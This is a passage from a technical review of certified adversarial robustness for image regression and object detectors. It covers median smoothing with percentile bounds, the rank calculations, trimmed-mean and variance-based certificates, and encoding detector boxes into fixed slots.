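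Zhang and Frank criticise regression certificates that rely only on probabilities because they discard information about how the smoothed output changes around x, including its slope. In the sine example, this slope is almost zero. Their own bounds use the slope but apply to the mean.

It is hard to measure how loose the bound is on real detectors. Chiang and colleagues attacked their most robust smoothed detector and reduced its recall, the share of real objects it finds, by only 1.1 per cent. They concluded that the certificate is probably quite loose. However, their attack, called DAG, targets a detector's classification stage and not the box positions, and they estimated each of its 20 steps from only five noisy samples. Salman and colleagues found that attacks on smoothed classifiers got stronger as samples were added, up to about 128. A stronger attack aimed at the boxes might therefore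 have reduced recall further, so the 1.1 per cent drop is weak evidence of how loose the bound is.

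## Estimating the bounds from samples: noise level, sample size and confidence

The percentile bound is defined over infinitely many noisy runs, so an operator has to estimate its percentiles from a finite sample. If the operator makes 2,000 runs and takes the 92.5th percentile of the results, the estimate is below the true percentile about half the time, which makes the certificate too narrow. The operator therefore uses a slightly more extreme value, chosen to lie beyond the true percentile with confidence c.

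### The algorithm

Chiang and colleagues certify a single output as follows.

1. Choose the noise level σ, the radius ε, the number of noisy copies n and the confidence level c, and compute the lower and upper percentile levels.
2. Use these numbers to find two ranks, a low one and a high one.
3. Run the base model on n noisy copies of the input and sort the outputs from the smallest, K₁, to the largest, Kₙ.
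4. Report the middle output as the prediction, and the outputs at the two ranks as its limits.

The q-th smallest output, K_q, is called an order statistic. For a box, the operator sorts each coordinate separately. The ranks depend only on n, c and ε/σ, so the operator can compute them once and reuse them for every input.

### The rank condition

Let U be the true percentile at the upper level. K_q is a valid upper limit if it is at least U, and it fails only if q or more of the n outputs lie below U. Each output does so with a probability no greater than the upper level. Since the runs are independent, the number below U follows a binomial distribution, written Bin(n, upper level) when that probability equals the upper level. Therefore

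P(K_q ≥ U) ≥ P(Bin(n, upper level) ≤ q − 1).

For the upper limit, the operator picks the smallest q that makes the right-hand side at least c, and for the lower limit, the largest q for which P(Bin(n, lower level) ≥ q) is at least c. With median smoothing, the two ranks add up to n + 1.

This argument doesn't assume any particular distribution for the outputs. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) gives the same kind of bound and notes that it holds for any sample size, even if the outputs are not continuous. Zhang and Frank instead assume that their estimates of a variance and a slope are roughly normally distributed, and they acknowledge that this gives no strict guarantee for a finite sample.

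Chiang and colleagues' formula for this probability (equation 6) appears to be off by one. It adds the binomial probabilities of 1 to q outputs below U, but the derivation above requires 0 to q − 1. If U lies between K_{i−1} and K_i, then i − 1 outputs are below it, but the formula uses the probability of i. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016), which uses a percentile interval for a different purpose, agrees with the derivation that the i-th smallest value exceeds the percentile exactly when fewer than i observations lie below it.

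With 2,000 runs, the error hardly matters, lowering the upper rank by one and raising the chance of an invalid limit from 0.7 to 1.1 in 100,000, just over the permitted 1 in 100,000. It matters much more when there are few runs. For example, with ten runs at ε/σ = 1.44, the formula gives 99.999 per cent confidence that the largest output is a valid upper limit, but the true confidence is 54 per cent.

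Chiang and colleagues also set K₀, the value below the smallest output, to 0. This is a safe lower limit for box coordinates, but K₀ needs to be minus infinity for a model with negative outputs.

### The ranks for 2,000 runs

Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.999 per cent. At ε/σ = 1.44 the upper level is 92.5 per cent, so on average 1,850 outputs lie below the true percentile, with a standard deviation of about 12. The rank condition gives an upper rank of 1,899 and a lower rank of 102. The sample's 95th percentile therefore replaces the true 92.5th percentile, and its 5th replaces the true 7.5th.

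The table shows how the upper limit improves with more runs. The last column again assumes that the noisy positions of a box edge are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

| Noisy copies n | Upper rank | Percentile of the sample | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 148 | 100th | ±7.9 pixels |
| 500 | 486 | 97.2nd | ±5.7 pixels |
| 1,000 | 959 | 95.9th | ±5.2 pixels |
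| 2,000 | 1,899 | 95.0th | ±4.9 pixels |
| 10,000 | 9,361 | 93.6th | ±4.6 pixels |
| Unlimited | – | 92.5th | ±4.3 pixels |

Going from 2,000 to 10,000 runs takes five times as much computation and narrows this interval by only 0.3 pixels on each side. More runs help more when the outputs form two clusters. With 2,000 runs, the interval stays in the main cluster only if at most 101 of them, or 5 per cent, fall in a minority cluster above the median. With unlimited runs, this limit rises to 7.5 per cent.

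Raising the confidence level loosens the bound comparatively little. At 99.9 per cent confidence the upper rank would be 1,886, a shift of only 13 ranks for a hundredfold reduction in the permitted failure rate.

### The smallest sample and the largest radius

The largest output is the most extreme limit a sample can provide. It fails if all n outputs lie below U, which can happen with probability (upper level)ⁿ. A finite upper limit therefore requires

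n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(upper level).

At ε/σ = 1.44 and c = 99.999 per cent, this gives a minimum of 148 runs. With fewer, the operator can't report a finite limit at that confidence, however closely the outputs agree. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) notes that exact intervals of this kind have a minimum sample size for each percentile and confidence level, and that extreme percentiles need much larger samples than central ones.

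The same condition sets the largest radius that a given sample can certify. With 2,000 runs, the upper level can't exceed 99.43 per cent, so ε can't exceed about 2.5σ, or 0.63 at σ = 0.25. The maximum is about 3.0σ with 10,000 runs and 3.7σ with 100,000, so a modest increase in radius requires many more runs. Near the maximum radius, the certificate also depends on the single most extreme run, so one infinite output makes the upper bound infinite.

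### Many bounds on one image

The confidence level c applies to a single limit, but a detector needs many. An image with 20 boxes needs 200 limits, because each box has 5 numbers, counting the label, and each number has 2 limits. If each limit fails with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one fails is at most 200 in 100,000, so the operator can be 99.8 per cent confident that all the limits on that image hold. Chiang and colleagues tested 5,000 images. If each had 20 boxes, the expected number of images with an invalid limit would be at most 10.

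This calculation, called a union bound, adds up the failure probabilities. It is valid even when the failures are related, as they are here because all 200 limits come from the same noisy copies.

To be 99.999 per cent confident in the whole image, the operator divides the permitted failure probability by 200. The upper rank then rises from 1,899 to 1,910, which widens the interval in the example from ±4.9 to ±5.1 pixels. The minimum number of runs rises from 148 to 216. Because the number of detected boxes depends on the noise, the operator has to fix the number of limits in advance or allow for the largest number possible.

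### The deployed median is also an estimate

The certificate bounds the true median at x + δ, but the deployed system only estimates that median, by drawing fresh noise and reporting the median output of its own runs. Chiang and colleagues take the output at rank n/2, rounded down, so with 2,000 runs they report the 1,000th. In the box-edge example, this estimate is typically less than a tenth of a pixel from the true median.

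The error can be much larger when the outputs form two clusters and the deployed system uses fewer runs to save time. Suppose 5 per cent of the outputs at x belong to a minority cluster. At ε/σ = 1.44, an attack can raise that share to 42 per cent, which leaves the true median in the main cluster. But with only 100 runs, there is about a 4 per cent chance that more than half land in the minority cluster, which moves the reported position by the full distance between the clusters. With 2,000 runs, this practically never happens.

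The percentile bound can account for this error. With 2,000 runs, the reported value is at or below the true 54.7th percentile at x + δ with 99.999 per cent confidence, so the operator certifies that percentile instead of the 50th for the upper limit, and the 45.3rd for the lower limit. This is equivalent to adding 0.12σ to the radius. It raises the upper rank to about 1,924 and widens the interval in the example from ±4.9 to ±5.3 pixels. If the deployed system makes only 100 runs, the addition is about 0.52σ and the interval is about ±7 pixels, even if the certificate still uses 2,000 runs.

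The operator estimates the limits once, when certifying the input, but the deployed system estimates the median from new samples, with a new sampling error, every time it runs. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets another chance at a failure each time, so the permitted failure probability must account for the expected number of attempts.

### Choosing the noise level

For a fixed radius ε, raising the noise level σ reduces ε/σ and moves the two percentile levels closer to 50 per cent. It also makes the base model's outputs vary more. If the outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the certified interval is ±s·ε/σ, so doubling σ narrows the interval only if s less than doubles.

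Too much noise can also produce a narrow certificate for a useless prediction. If the noise obscures the image, the model may give nearly the same answer every time, so the operator has to check accuracy as well as the interval's width. In *FS-IQA*, Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025) measured how noise affects three models that score photograph quality. They applied median smoothing to the models and compared the smoothed scores with human ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows their results alongside the requirements of a certificate for ε = 0.36 at 99.999 per cent confidence.

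| Noise level σ | Percentiles that limit the median | Minimum number of runs | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02nd and 99.98th | about 72,000 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 7.5th and 92.5th | 148 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 23.6th and 76.4th | 43 | −0.04 |

At σ = 0.5, computing a certificate takes little work, but the scores are no longer related to quality. Denoising the copies before passing them to the model raised their correlation with quality to 0.63. Image quality is an especially hard case because noise is itself a defect that these models are meant to detect.

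Training on noisy images also helps. Hase and colleagues expect a classifier trained at one noise level to work best when smoothed at a similar level.

The best noise level varies widely between tasks. Zhang and Frank tried levels from 0.06 to 0.75 with α-smoothing, which averages the outputs after discarding a share α at each end. The largest average radius came at σ = 0.06 for the angle of a rotated digit and at σ = 0.75 for a person's age. For the digits, α-smoothing certified nothing at σ = 0.5 or above. In the age test, the best setting discarded 49 per cent at each end, leaving only the 2 per cent of outputs around the median. An operator therefore has to compare several noise levels on separate images from the intended task and choose one before certifying new inputs.

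### Noise levels that depend on the input

A single noise level is a compromise, since some images remain readable under heavy noise and others don't. But the operator can't safely try several levels on each incoming image and keep the one with the best certificate. An attacker could change the image so that a different level gives the best certificate, and the percentile bound only applies when the original and changed images receive the same level of noise.

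*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solved this problem for classifiers. The paper proved that the usual certificate still holds as long as the noise level is constant within the certified radius, even if it changes elsewhere. A first smoothed classifier chooses a noise level from a short list, and a certificate shows how far an attacker can move the image without changing that choice. A second classifier, smoothed at the chosen level, then labels the image. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their failure probabilities add up.

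On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1, this method certified 16 to 20 per cent more images, in relative terms, than earlier methods with variable noise. It needed about 60 per cent more computation than ordinary smoothing. Because it chooses from a short list of noise levels, it is easier to certify completely than Hase and colleagues' selector, which can choose any level in a range.

Sun and colleagues tested only classification, and Hase and colleagues' system also outputs a class label. Sun and colleagues' argument should also work for median smoothing, because if the noise level can't change within the radius, the percentile bound applies there as usual. However, they train the first stage to choose the noise level with the largest certified radius, and a regression version would have to be trained to weigh the width of the interval against accuracy instead.

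### Reducing the cost of sampling

Smoothing takes roughly n times as much computation as running the base model once. Shumitskaya and colleagues needed about 4 seconds per image for 2,000 runs of their quality models on a high-end graphics processor. Classifiers usually need more runs, between 10,000 and 100,000 per input, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*.

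Stopping early on easy inputs saves runs, but the ranks above are valid only if the operator fixes n in advance. An operator who checks the interval after every hundred runs and stops when it looks narrow enough has many chances to be misled by a lucky draw. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the operator checks them. It applies them to smoothed classifiers' scores, which lie within a known range.

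Lin and colleagues avoid most of the runs by running the classifier once and approximating its response to noise with a linear function. They use this function to derive an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, then sample from that distribution, which is much faster than running the network. They report that certification takes nearly ten times less computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that it runs up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. However, their confidence interval covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution. The guarantee also depends on how closely that distribution matches the network's real behaviour under noise, so it is weaker than one based on running the network itself. They tested the method only on classifiers.

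Shumitskaya and colleagues reduced the computation needed for a numerical output. Most of a quality model's computation goes into turning the image into a list of features. So they computed 512 features once, added the noise to them instead of to the image, and ran only the small final part of the network 2,000 times. This cut the time for a prediction from 3.8 seconds to 33 milliseconds, and the rank correlation stayed at 0.91 for all three noise levels. When they ran the model repeatedly on one image, the smoothed score varied by only 0.06 per cent.

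The saving disappears when the operator wants a certificate. The percentile bound covers changes to the features, and converting these into changes to the image requires a slow calculation of how sensitive the features are to each pixel. A certified prediction took 6.9 seconds, compared with 4.2 for ordinary median smoothing. The conversion also assumes the feature computation is linear near the image, so the resulting radius is an estimate, not a proven limit.

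## When to use a trimmed mean or gradient information instead of the median

The median has three main alternatives for certifying a single real output, such as an angle or one edge of a box. *RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) certifies the probability that the output stays in a region the user accepts. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) averages the outputs after discarding the extremes. Zhang and Frank keep the ordinary mean and bound its shift using the variance of the outputs and the slope of the smoothed model.

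The median is the safer default because its limits are valid at any sample size and rare extreme outputs don't widen them. The mean with gradient information can give a tighter certificate when the radius is small compared with the noise level, but its confidence level is approximate.

### RS-Reg: the probability of an acceptable output

In RS-Reg, the user chooses a region of acceptable outputs, such as all positions within 10 pixels of a target, and a probability P. The certificate guarantees that the output falls in this region with probability at least P under any attack within the radius. If the operator runs the base model once, on a single noisy copy, the radius is

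ε = σ·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)),

where p_A is the probability that a noisy output at x is acceptable. This is the attack size at which the lower limit on the probability of an acceptable output falls to P. If 99 per cent of the noisy outputs are acceptable and P is 90 per cent, the radius is 0.26 at σ = 0.25. With P = 50 per cent it is 0.58, the same as for a smoothed classifier with the two classes "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

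The outputs don't need to be bounded because the operator only counts how many are acceptable. This count gives an exact lower limit on p_A at any sample size. If the model has several outputs, the overall radius is the smallest of their individual radii, so the operator can enlarge it by widening the acceptable region for the most sensitive output or excluding that output.

An operator would normally combine many noisy runs, so a guarantee for a single run is of limited use. *RS-Reg* therefore also certifies the average of many runs, but only for bounded outputs. Suppose a box edge lies between 0 and 416, the user accepts values from 188 to 228, and the acceptable outputs average exactly 208. An unacceptable output can be at most 208 pixels from this average, so the overall average stays between 188 and 228 if at most 20/208, or 9.6 per cent, of the runs are unacceptable. If p_A is 99.9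 per cent, the radius with unlimited runs is 0.45 at σ = 0.25. The certificate that uses only the mean and the range gave 0.030 for the same tolerance.

This calculation assumes that the acceptable outputs still average about 208 under attack, but an attacker might push them all towards 228. The paper removes the assumption with a "discounted" certificate, which guarantees a wider region for the average than for the single runs. In the example, the average stays within 40 pixels of 208 if no more than 10.6 per cent of the runs are more than 20 pixels away. In a simulation with a two-input function, averaging improved the radius only slightly over a single run, and only at points where the assumption held.

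### α-smoothing: discarding the extremes

When the share α trimmed from each end is 0, α-smoothing reports the mean, and as α approaches one half it reports the median.

The proof counts unacceptable outputs. If there are no more than αn of them, trimming removes them all, even if they all lie on the same side. The remaining outputs are acceptable, and so is their average, because the accepted region is an interval without gaps. If each run is acceptable with probability q, the trimmed mean is therefore acceptable with a probability of at least

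P(Bin(n, 1 − q) ≤ αn),

with αn rounded to a whole number. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues give an example with 50 runs and q = 0.9. Trimming 15 per cent at each end raises the probability of an acceptable result from 90 to 94 per cent, and trimming 20 per cent raises it to 99 per cent. With no trimming, the guaranteed probability is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, because a single unbounded output can ruin the average.

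The radius is σ·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q*)), where q* is the value of q at which this probability equals P. The theorem covers both bounded and unbounded outputs, although Shumitskaya and colleagues say the α-smoothing radius requires bounded ones. The guarantee also covers the output that the deployed system computes from its n runs, so the operator doesn't need the allowance for sampling error that median smoothing requires.

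More trimming never reduces this radius. With unlimited runs, q* equals 1 − α, so q* falls towards one half as the trimmed mean approaches the median. Trimming less can make the prediction more accurate. When the outputs are normally distributed, the variance of a large sample's median is about 57 per cent higher than that of its mean, so a lightly trimmed mean gives a steadier prediction than the median from the same number of runs.

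### Why the percentile bound is tighter than α-smoothing's

Even when α-smoothing reports almost the median, its certificate is looser than the percentile bound unless all the unacceptable outputs are on one side. This is because α-smoothing counts unacceptable outputs on both sides together, while the percentile bound treats each side separately. Suppose 92.5 per cent of the outputs are acceptable, 3.75 per cent are too low and 3.75 per cent are too high. With unlimited runs and α close to one half, α-smoothing gives a radius of 1.44σ. The percentile bound gives 1.78σ, because 96.25 per cent of the outputs lie below the acceptable region's upper end and 96.25 per cent lie above its lower end.

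The difference is greater when the outputs are widely spread. α-smoothing certifies nothing unless more than half of the outputs are acceptable, but the median can have a positive certified radius with far fewer. Suppose a model's predicted angle is normally distributed under noise with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and the user accepts errors of up to 10 degrees in either direction. Only 38 per cent of the outputs are acceptable, so α-smoothing gives no certificate. With unlimited runs, the percentile bound guarantees that the median stays within 10 degrees up to a radius of σ/2.

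An operator who prefers a trimmed mean for its accuracy can also certify it with percentiles. With unlimited runs, the trimmed mean is the average of all the percentiles between α and 1 − α. The percentile bound gives each of these percentiles an upper and a lower limit under attack. The average of the upper limits is an upper limit for the trimmed mean, and the average of the lower limits is a lower limit.

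### The camera experiments

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested α-smoothing on DSAC*, which estimates a camera's position from a photograph. They used three outdoor scenes from the Cambridge Landmarks collection, with 343 to 760 images each, and accepted errors of 1 or 5 metres depending on the scene. P was 80 per cent for two scenes and 90 per cent for the third. For each image, they estimated p_A from 100 runs and made the prediction from 10 runs with α = 0.35.

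The comparison used the median position error, with a penalty of 1.5 metres for each image whose certified radius was smaller than the attack. α-smoothing had a lower error than the base model in all three scenes and at every attack size. RS-Reg nearly matched α-smoothing in one scene, but only with a 200 per cent discount, which made the accepted region three times as wide.

This isn't clear evidence that trimming is better than the median. Thirty-five per cent of 10 runs is 3.5. If the method rounds this up, as it does in the paper's example with 50 runs, it discards four outputs at each end and averages the middle two, which gives the usual median of ten numbers.

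The confidence level was also only 75 per cent, so the lower limit on p_A may be too high for as many as one image in four. If all 100 runs are acceptable, the limit is 98.6 per cent at this confidence level, but it would be 89.1 per cent at the 99.999 per cent level that Chiang and colleagues used. For the scene with σ = 0.05, this would reduce the largest possible radius from 0.088 to 0.039.

### Limiting the mean's shift with its variance and slope

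Zhang and Frank start from the variance C of the base model's outputs under noise. An attack changes how likely each noisy copy is, by the density ratio from the first section. This ratio has variance exp(ε²/σ²) − 1, and the mean can't shift by more than the product of the two standard deviations:

shift ≤ √C · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1).

Setting the shift equal to the output tolerance T and solving for ε gives the certified radius:

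R = σ·√(log(1 + T²/C)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The outputs can be unbounded as long as their variance is finite. If a box edge has a standard deviation of 3 pixels under noise and the tolerance is 20 pixels, the radius is 0.49 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.030 from the mean and the range. The radius grows slowly with T because of the logarithm.

The variance measures how much the output changes under noise, but not in which direction of the input it changes. Zhang and Frank therefore add the gradient of the smoothed model, the list of its slopes with respect to each input value. Its length G is the slope in the steepest direction. The bound becomes

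shift ≤ √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²) + ε·G.

The formula splits the base model into a linear trend and a remainder. An attack of size ε can move the trend by ε·G. Under noise, the trend accounts for σ²G² of the variance, which leaves C − σ²G² for the remainder. The formula's first term is the most the remainder can add to the shift. There is no simple formula for the radius, so the operator searches for the largest ε at which the total shift stays within T.

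The operator doesn't need access to the network's weights, because the gradient equals the average product of the output and the added noise, divided by σ². Only the gradient's length matters, and according to Zhang and Frank, estimating every component would take too many samples. They also derive a version that uses the mean and range of the outputs, which they used for the digit and age experiments below. This version requires a numerical search for the worst-case function.

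### What each certificate guarantees

| Method | Deployed prediction | Guarantee under attack | Centre of the guarantee | Bounded outputs needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | Median | Stays between two limits | None; the limits are percentiles of the outputs at x | No |
| RS-Reg, single run | One noisy output | In the accepted region with probability P | The true value y | No |
| RS-Reg, average | Mean | In the accepted region with probability P | The true value y | Yes |
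| α-smoothing | Trimmed mean | In the accepted region with probability P | The base model's output f(x) | No |
| Variance and slope | Mean | Shifts by at most T | The smoothed output g(x) | No, but a known range tightens the bound |

The region's centre matters because the true value is unknown when the system is in use, and the base model's output isn't the deployed prediction. A region around the true value is useful for testing because it covers both accuracy and stability. Zhang and Frank object that centring the region on the smoothed prediction invalidates the proofs of RS-Reg and α-smoothing, because the centre is then random. An operator can avoid this by fixing the region with one batch of noisy runs and then estimating p_A from a separate batch, as Cohen and colleagues did when choosing a classifier's leading class.

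### The certificates on a linear function

A linear example shows how much each certificate overestimates the true shift. Suppose a linear function's outputs under noise have standard deviation s. At ε/σ = 1.44, an attack can move the mean, the median or the trimmed mean by at most 1.44s. The table shows the certified interval from each method, assuming unlimited runs and an accepted region centred on f(x). These figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from the papers.

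| Certificate | Certified interval |
|---|---|
| Median, percentile bound | ±1.44s |
| Mean, variance and slope | ±1.44s |
| α-smoothing, α close to 0.5 | ±1.78s |
| α-smoothing, α = 0.35 | ±2.12s |
| Mean, variance alone | ±2.64s |
| RS-Reg, single run, P = 90% | ±2.94s |

Using the slope makes the variance bound tight here because a linear function has no remainder. C equals σ²G², so the first term of the shift formula is zero and the second is 1.44s.

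At this ratio, knowing the slope helps most when the function is linear. If the smoothed model is completely flat, the bound is ±2.21s, and for some slopes in between it is ±2.64s, the same as with the variance alone. The earlier sine example is almost completely flat after smoothing, so an attacker can hardly move either its mean or its median. The next table compares the calculated bounds for that function.

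| ε/σ | Median, percentile bound | Mean, variance and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.80s | ±0.18s |
| 1 | ±1.24s | ±0.85s |
| 1.44 | ±1.38s | ±2.21s |
| 2 | ±1.41s | ±7.04s |

For this function, the slope gives the tighter bound up to a radius of about 1.2σ. Beyond that, the exponential term grows quickly, because the remainder might take rare, very large values that an attack could make common.

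### Zhang and Frank's experiments

Zhang and Frank compared their certificates with α-smoothing on 100 rotated MNIST digits, ten for each digit, and 100 UTKFace faces. They used a ready-made age model for the faces. The tolerances were again 10 degrees for the digits and 6 years for the faces. For each method, they reported the setting with the largest mean radius.

| Task | Mean radius, range and variance | Mean radius, range, variance and slope | Mean radius, α-smoothing |
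|---|---|---|---|
| Digit angle | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.120 |
| Age | 1.651 | 2.152 | 0.817 |

For the digits, Zhang and Frank's method did better than α-smoothing only when it used the gradient. For the ages, it did better with or without it. With the gradient, its radius was larger than α-smoothing's on 94 of the 100 digits and 76 of the 100 faces. α-smoothing certified nothing on 6 digits and 59 faces.

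A large radius is of little use if the prediction is wrong, so Zhang and Frank also measured the share of digits that were both certified and predicted to within 10 degrees. At a radius of 0.15, this share was 95 per cent for their method with the slope and 39 per cent for α-smoothing. At a radius of 0.05, the shares were 95 and 80 per cent, although α-smoothing had a smaller average error (3.56 degrees compared with 4.36).

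The slope formula without a range gave a larger mean radius than α-smoothing on all three artificial functions tested, at ten points each. The gap was smallest for a smooth bowl (0.250 against 0.231 at a tolerance of 0.5) and largest for two flat areas joined by a steep band (0.448 against 0.186).

None of these comparisons includes median smoothing with the percentile bound. The nearest substitute is α-smoothing with 49 per cent trimmed at each end, which was the best setting on the faces and on all three artificial functions. Its output is close to the median, but its certificate is looser. Median smoothing might still have certified some of the 59 faces left without a certificate, because α-smoothing fails when too few outputs fall in the accepted region, and the percentile bound can still give a positive radius in that case.

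Zhang and Frank mention median smoothing only as related work, and they incorrectly write that Chiang and colleagues "discretize the output space". The thresholds in the median smoothing proof are percentiles of the real-valued outputs, so the operator never sorts outputs into bins. Shumitskaya and colleagues state the same theorem for real-valued functions, and *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes regression smoothing as reporting the median of a continuous output.

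### How far to trust the estimated variance

Zhang and Frank report that the normal approximation behind their confidence intervals is highly accurate with 10,000 or more runs, but they used 5,000 for the age experiment and the artificial functions.

Rare outputs can make the approximation fail even when the range is known. Suppose a detector puts a box edge at 208 on almost every noisy copy but at 416 on one copy in 5,000. There is a 37 per cent chance that 5,000 runs all return 208. If they do, the estimated variance is zero, the approximate confidence interval has no width, and the certificate allows no shift. But an attack at ε/σ = 1.44 could move the mean by up to 3.7 pixels, so the true confidence is below the nominal 90 per cent. The median's upper and lower limits are both 208, which is correct.

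Zhang and Frank checked their certificates by attacking the smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5. For 82 of the 100 images, the attack found a change that moved the output beyond the tolerance, on average at 3.4 times the certified radius. For the other 18, it failed with changes up to size 5. On two images, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at 39 per cent of it. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, and two failures in 100 are within the 5 per cent they expected.

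### Where the mean gives a better certificate

When the outputs split almost evenly between two values, a certificate for the mean based on the variance can be much tighter than the percentile certificate for the median. Suppose half of the noisy runs put an edge near pixel 208 and half near 308, each with a spread of 3 pixels. At ε/σ = 0.5, the percentile bound only limits the median to between 209 and 307. The mean is 258, and the variance bound limits its shift to 27 pixels either way. If the smoothed model is flat at this point, including its slope in the bound reduces the limit to 9 pixels.

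A prediction of 258, between the two clusters, is a serious error for a box around a pedestrian, but a value between two plausible ages may be acceptable as an age estimate.

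## Turning a detector's variable list of boxes into a fixed vector

Percentile smoothing needs the same quantity from every noisy run, such as the left edge of one pedestrian's box. But one run of a detector may return three boxes, the next may return four, and another may return the same three in a different order. Taking the median of a left edge therefore requires a rule for grouping left edges across runs.

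Chiang and colleagues use an encoder, a fixed rule that writes the boxes from each run into numbered slots. Each slot holds five numbers, four for the corner coordinates and one for the label. The certificate is tight only if the same object lands in the same slot on nearly every run. In the published tests, the certified score with the best encoder was more than three times the score with the simplest, though a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper described this part as "various tricks" for one application.

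### The pipeline

The base model f now consists of a denoiser, a detector and the encoder, applied in that order. Chiang and colleagues certify an image as follows.

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add noise with σ = 0.25 to each.
2. Remove most of the noise from each copy with the denoiser.
3. Run the detector, including NMS, on each denoised copy.
4. Encode the boxes from each run into slots.
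5. For each number in each slot, sort the 2,000 values. Report the 1,000th as the prediction and, for ε = 0.36, the 102nd and 1,899th as its limits.
6. Convert the results back into boxes and labels.

The method works with any detector, because the percentile bound holds for every function of the noisy image. NMS therefore needs no separate analysis, even though a tiny change in a score can make it delete or restore a box. NMS uses the confidence score, and the encoder may sort by it, but the score isn't one of the five numbers, so the smoothed detector returns only boxes and labels.

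The encoder has to process each noisy run separately. Matching the boxes from every run to a reference list detected in the incoming image would break the proof, because an attacker who changes the image can also change the list. A clipping range computed from the input breaks the proof for the same reason.

### Why a denoiser doesn't weaken the guarantee

The percentile bound holds for any f, so f can begin by denoising the image. The attacker gains nothing from knowing exactly how the denoiser works.

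Retraining a detector on noisy images takes a lot of compute, and *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoising as the practical way to smooth a model without training it from scratch. Chiang and colleagues used DnCNN, a denoising network that other researchers had trained at σ = 0.25, and found denoising very important for both accuracy and certification. Removing most of the noise makes the detector's outputs agree more closely from run to run, which narrows the certified intervals.

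The noise must come before the denoiser. If the operator denoised the image first and then added noise, the certificate would cover changes to the denoised image, and the denoiser might turn an attack of size 0.36 into a larger change. A denoiser can also erase a small, distant pedestrian along with the noise. That makes the prediction worse, but the certificate remains valid for the whole pipeline's output.

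### Missing boxes

When a run returns fewer boxes than there are slots, the encoder fills the empty slots with a sentinel value, so every slot has a value on every run. Chiang and colleagues use infinity as the sentinel. All five numbers in an empty slot are infinite, so across runs each coordinate of a slot is infinite equally often. The slot's median box is therefore either complete or entirely absent.

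The operator sorts infinite values last, so the upper limit, the 1,899th value, is finite only if at most 101 runs lack the box. A box missing from more than about 5 per cent of the runs therefore has no finite upper limit and can't be certified.

| Runs without the box, out of 2,000 | Smoothed output | Guarantee at ε = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 101 | Box | Every coordinate has finite limits |
| 102 to 1,000 | Box | None, because an attack might remove the box |
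| 1,001 to 1,898 | No box | None, because an attack might make a box appear |
| 1,899 to 2,000 | No box | The slot stays empty |

The permitted share of misses depends strongly on the radius, as the next table shows for σ = 0.25 and a confidence level of 99.999 per cent.

| Radius ε | Largest share of misses, 2,000 runs | Largest share, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 30% | 34.5% |
| 0.25 | about 12% | 15.9% |
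| 0.36 | about 5% | 7.5% |
| 0.50 | about 1% | 2.3% |

Misses also loosen the certificate when there are too few of them to make it useless. Suppose the position of a box edge is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, over the runs that find the object. If every run finds it, the upper limit is typically 4.9 pixels above the median. With 50 misses, the 1,899th value is the 97th percentile of the remaining runs, and the limit is 5.8 pixels above the median. With 100 misses, it is the second-largest of the remaining values, typically 9.4 pixels above the median.

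The operator can't avoid this by taking percentiles over only the runs with a box. An attack can change which runs those are, and the percentile bound doesn't cover a set of runs that changes with the attack.

### Sorting the boxes within each run

The simplest encoder copies the boxes in the order the detector returns them and fills the remaining slots with infinity. That order can change with the noise, so two runs that find the same objects may put them in different slots. Chiang and colleagues tried sorting the boxes of each run by confidence score or by the position of their centres.

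Sorting by score puts the boxes most likely to be missing last, so when one disappears, the boxes before it keep their slots. But noise also changes the scores. If two cars have similar scores and swap places on 30 per cent of the runs, each slot contains a mixture of both cars, and its certified interval can stretch from one to the other.

Box positions are usually steadier than scores. Chiang and colleagues sort by vertical position and then by horizontal position, and they report that the order matters because horizontal position seems to be more informative. If the second sort is applied to the output of the first, the boxes end up ordered from left to right. Two objects at almost the same horizontal position, such as a cyclist and the bicycle underneath, can still swap places in the list.

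The main weakness of sorting by location is that a missed box can be anywhere in the list. Suppose an image contains a pedestrian, a car and a bicycle, with left edges at 60, 180 and 330. For simplicity, assume the detector always puts each edge in the same place and always finds the car and the bicycle, but misses the pedestrian on 200 of the 2,000 runs. The following table compares a single sorted list with an encoder that keeps a separate list for each label.

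| Slot | Left edge on 1,800 runs | Left edge on 200 runs | Median | Certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single list, slot 1 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 60 to 180 |
| Single list, slot 2 | 180 | 330 | 180 | 180 to 330 |
| Single list, slot 3 | 330 | ∞ | 330 | 330 to ∞ |
| Pedestrian list, slot 1 | 60 | ∞ | 60 | 60 to ∞ |
| Car list, slot 1 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 to 180 |
| Bicycle list, slot 1 | 330 | 330 | 330 | 330 to 330 |

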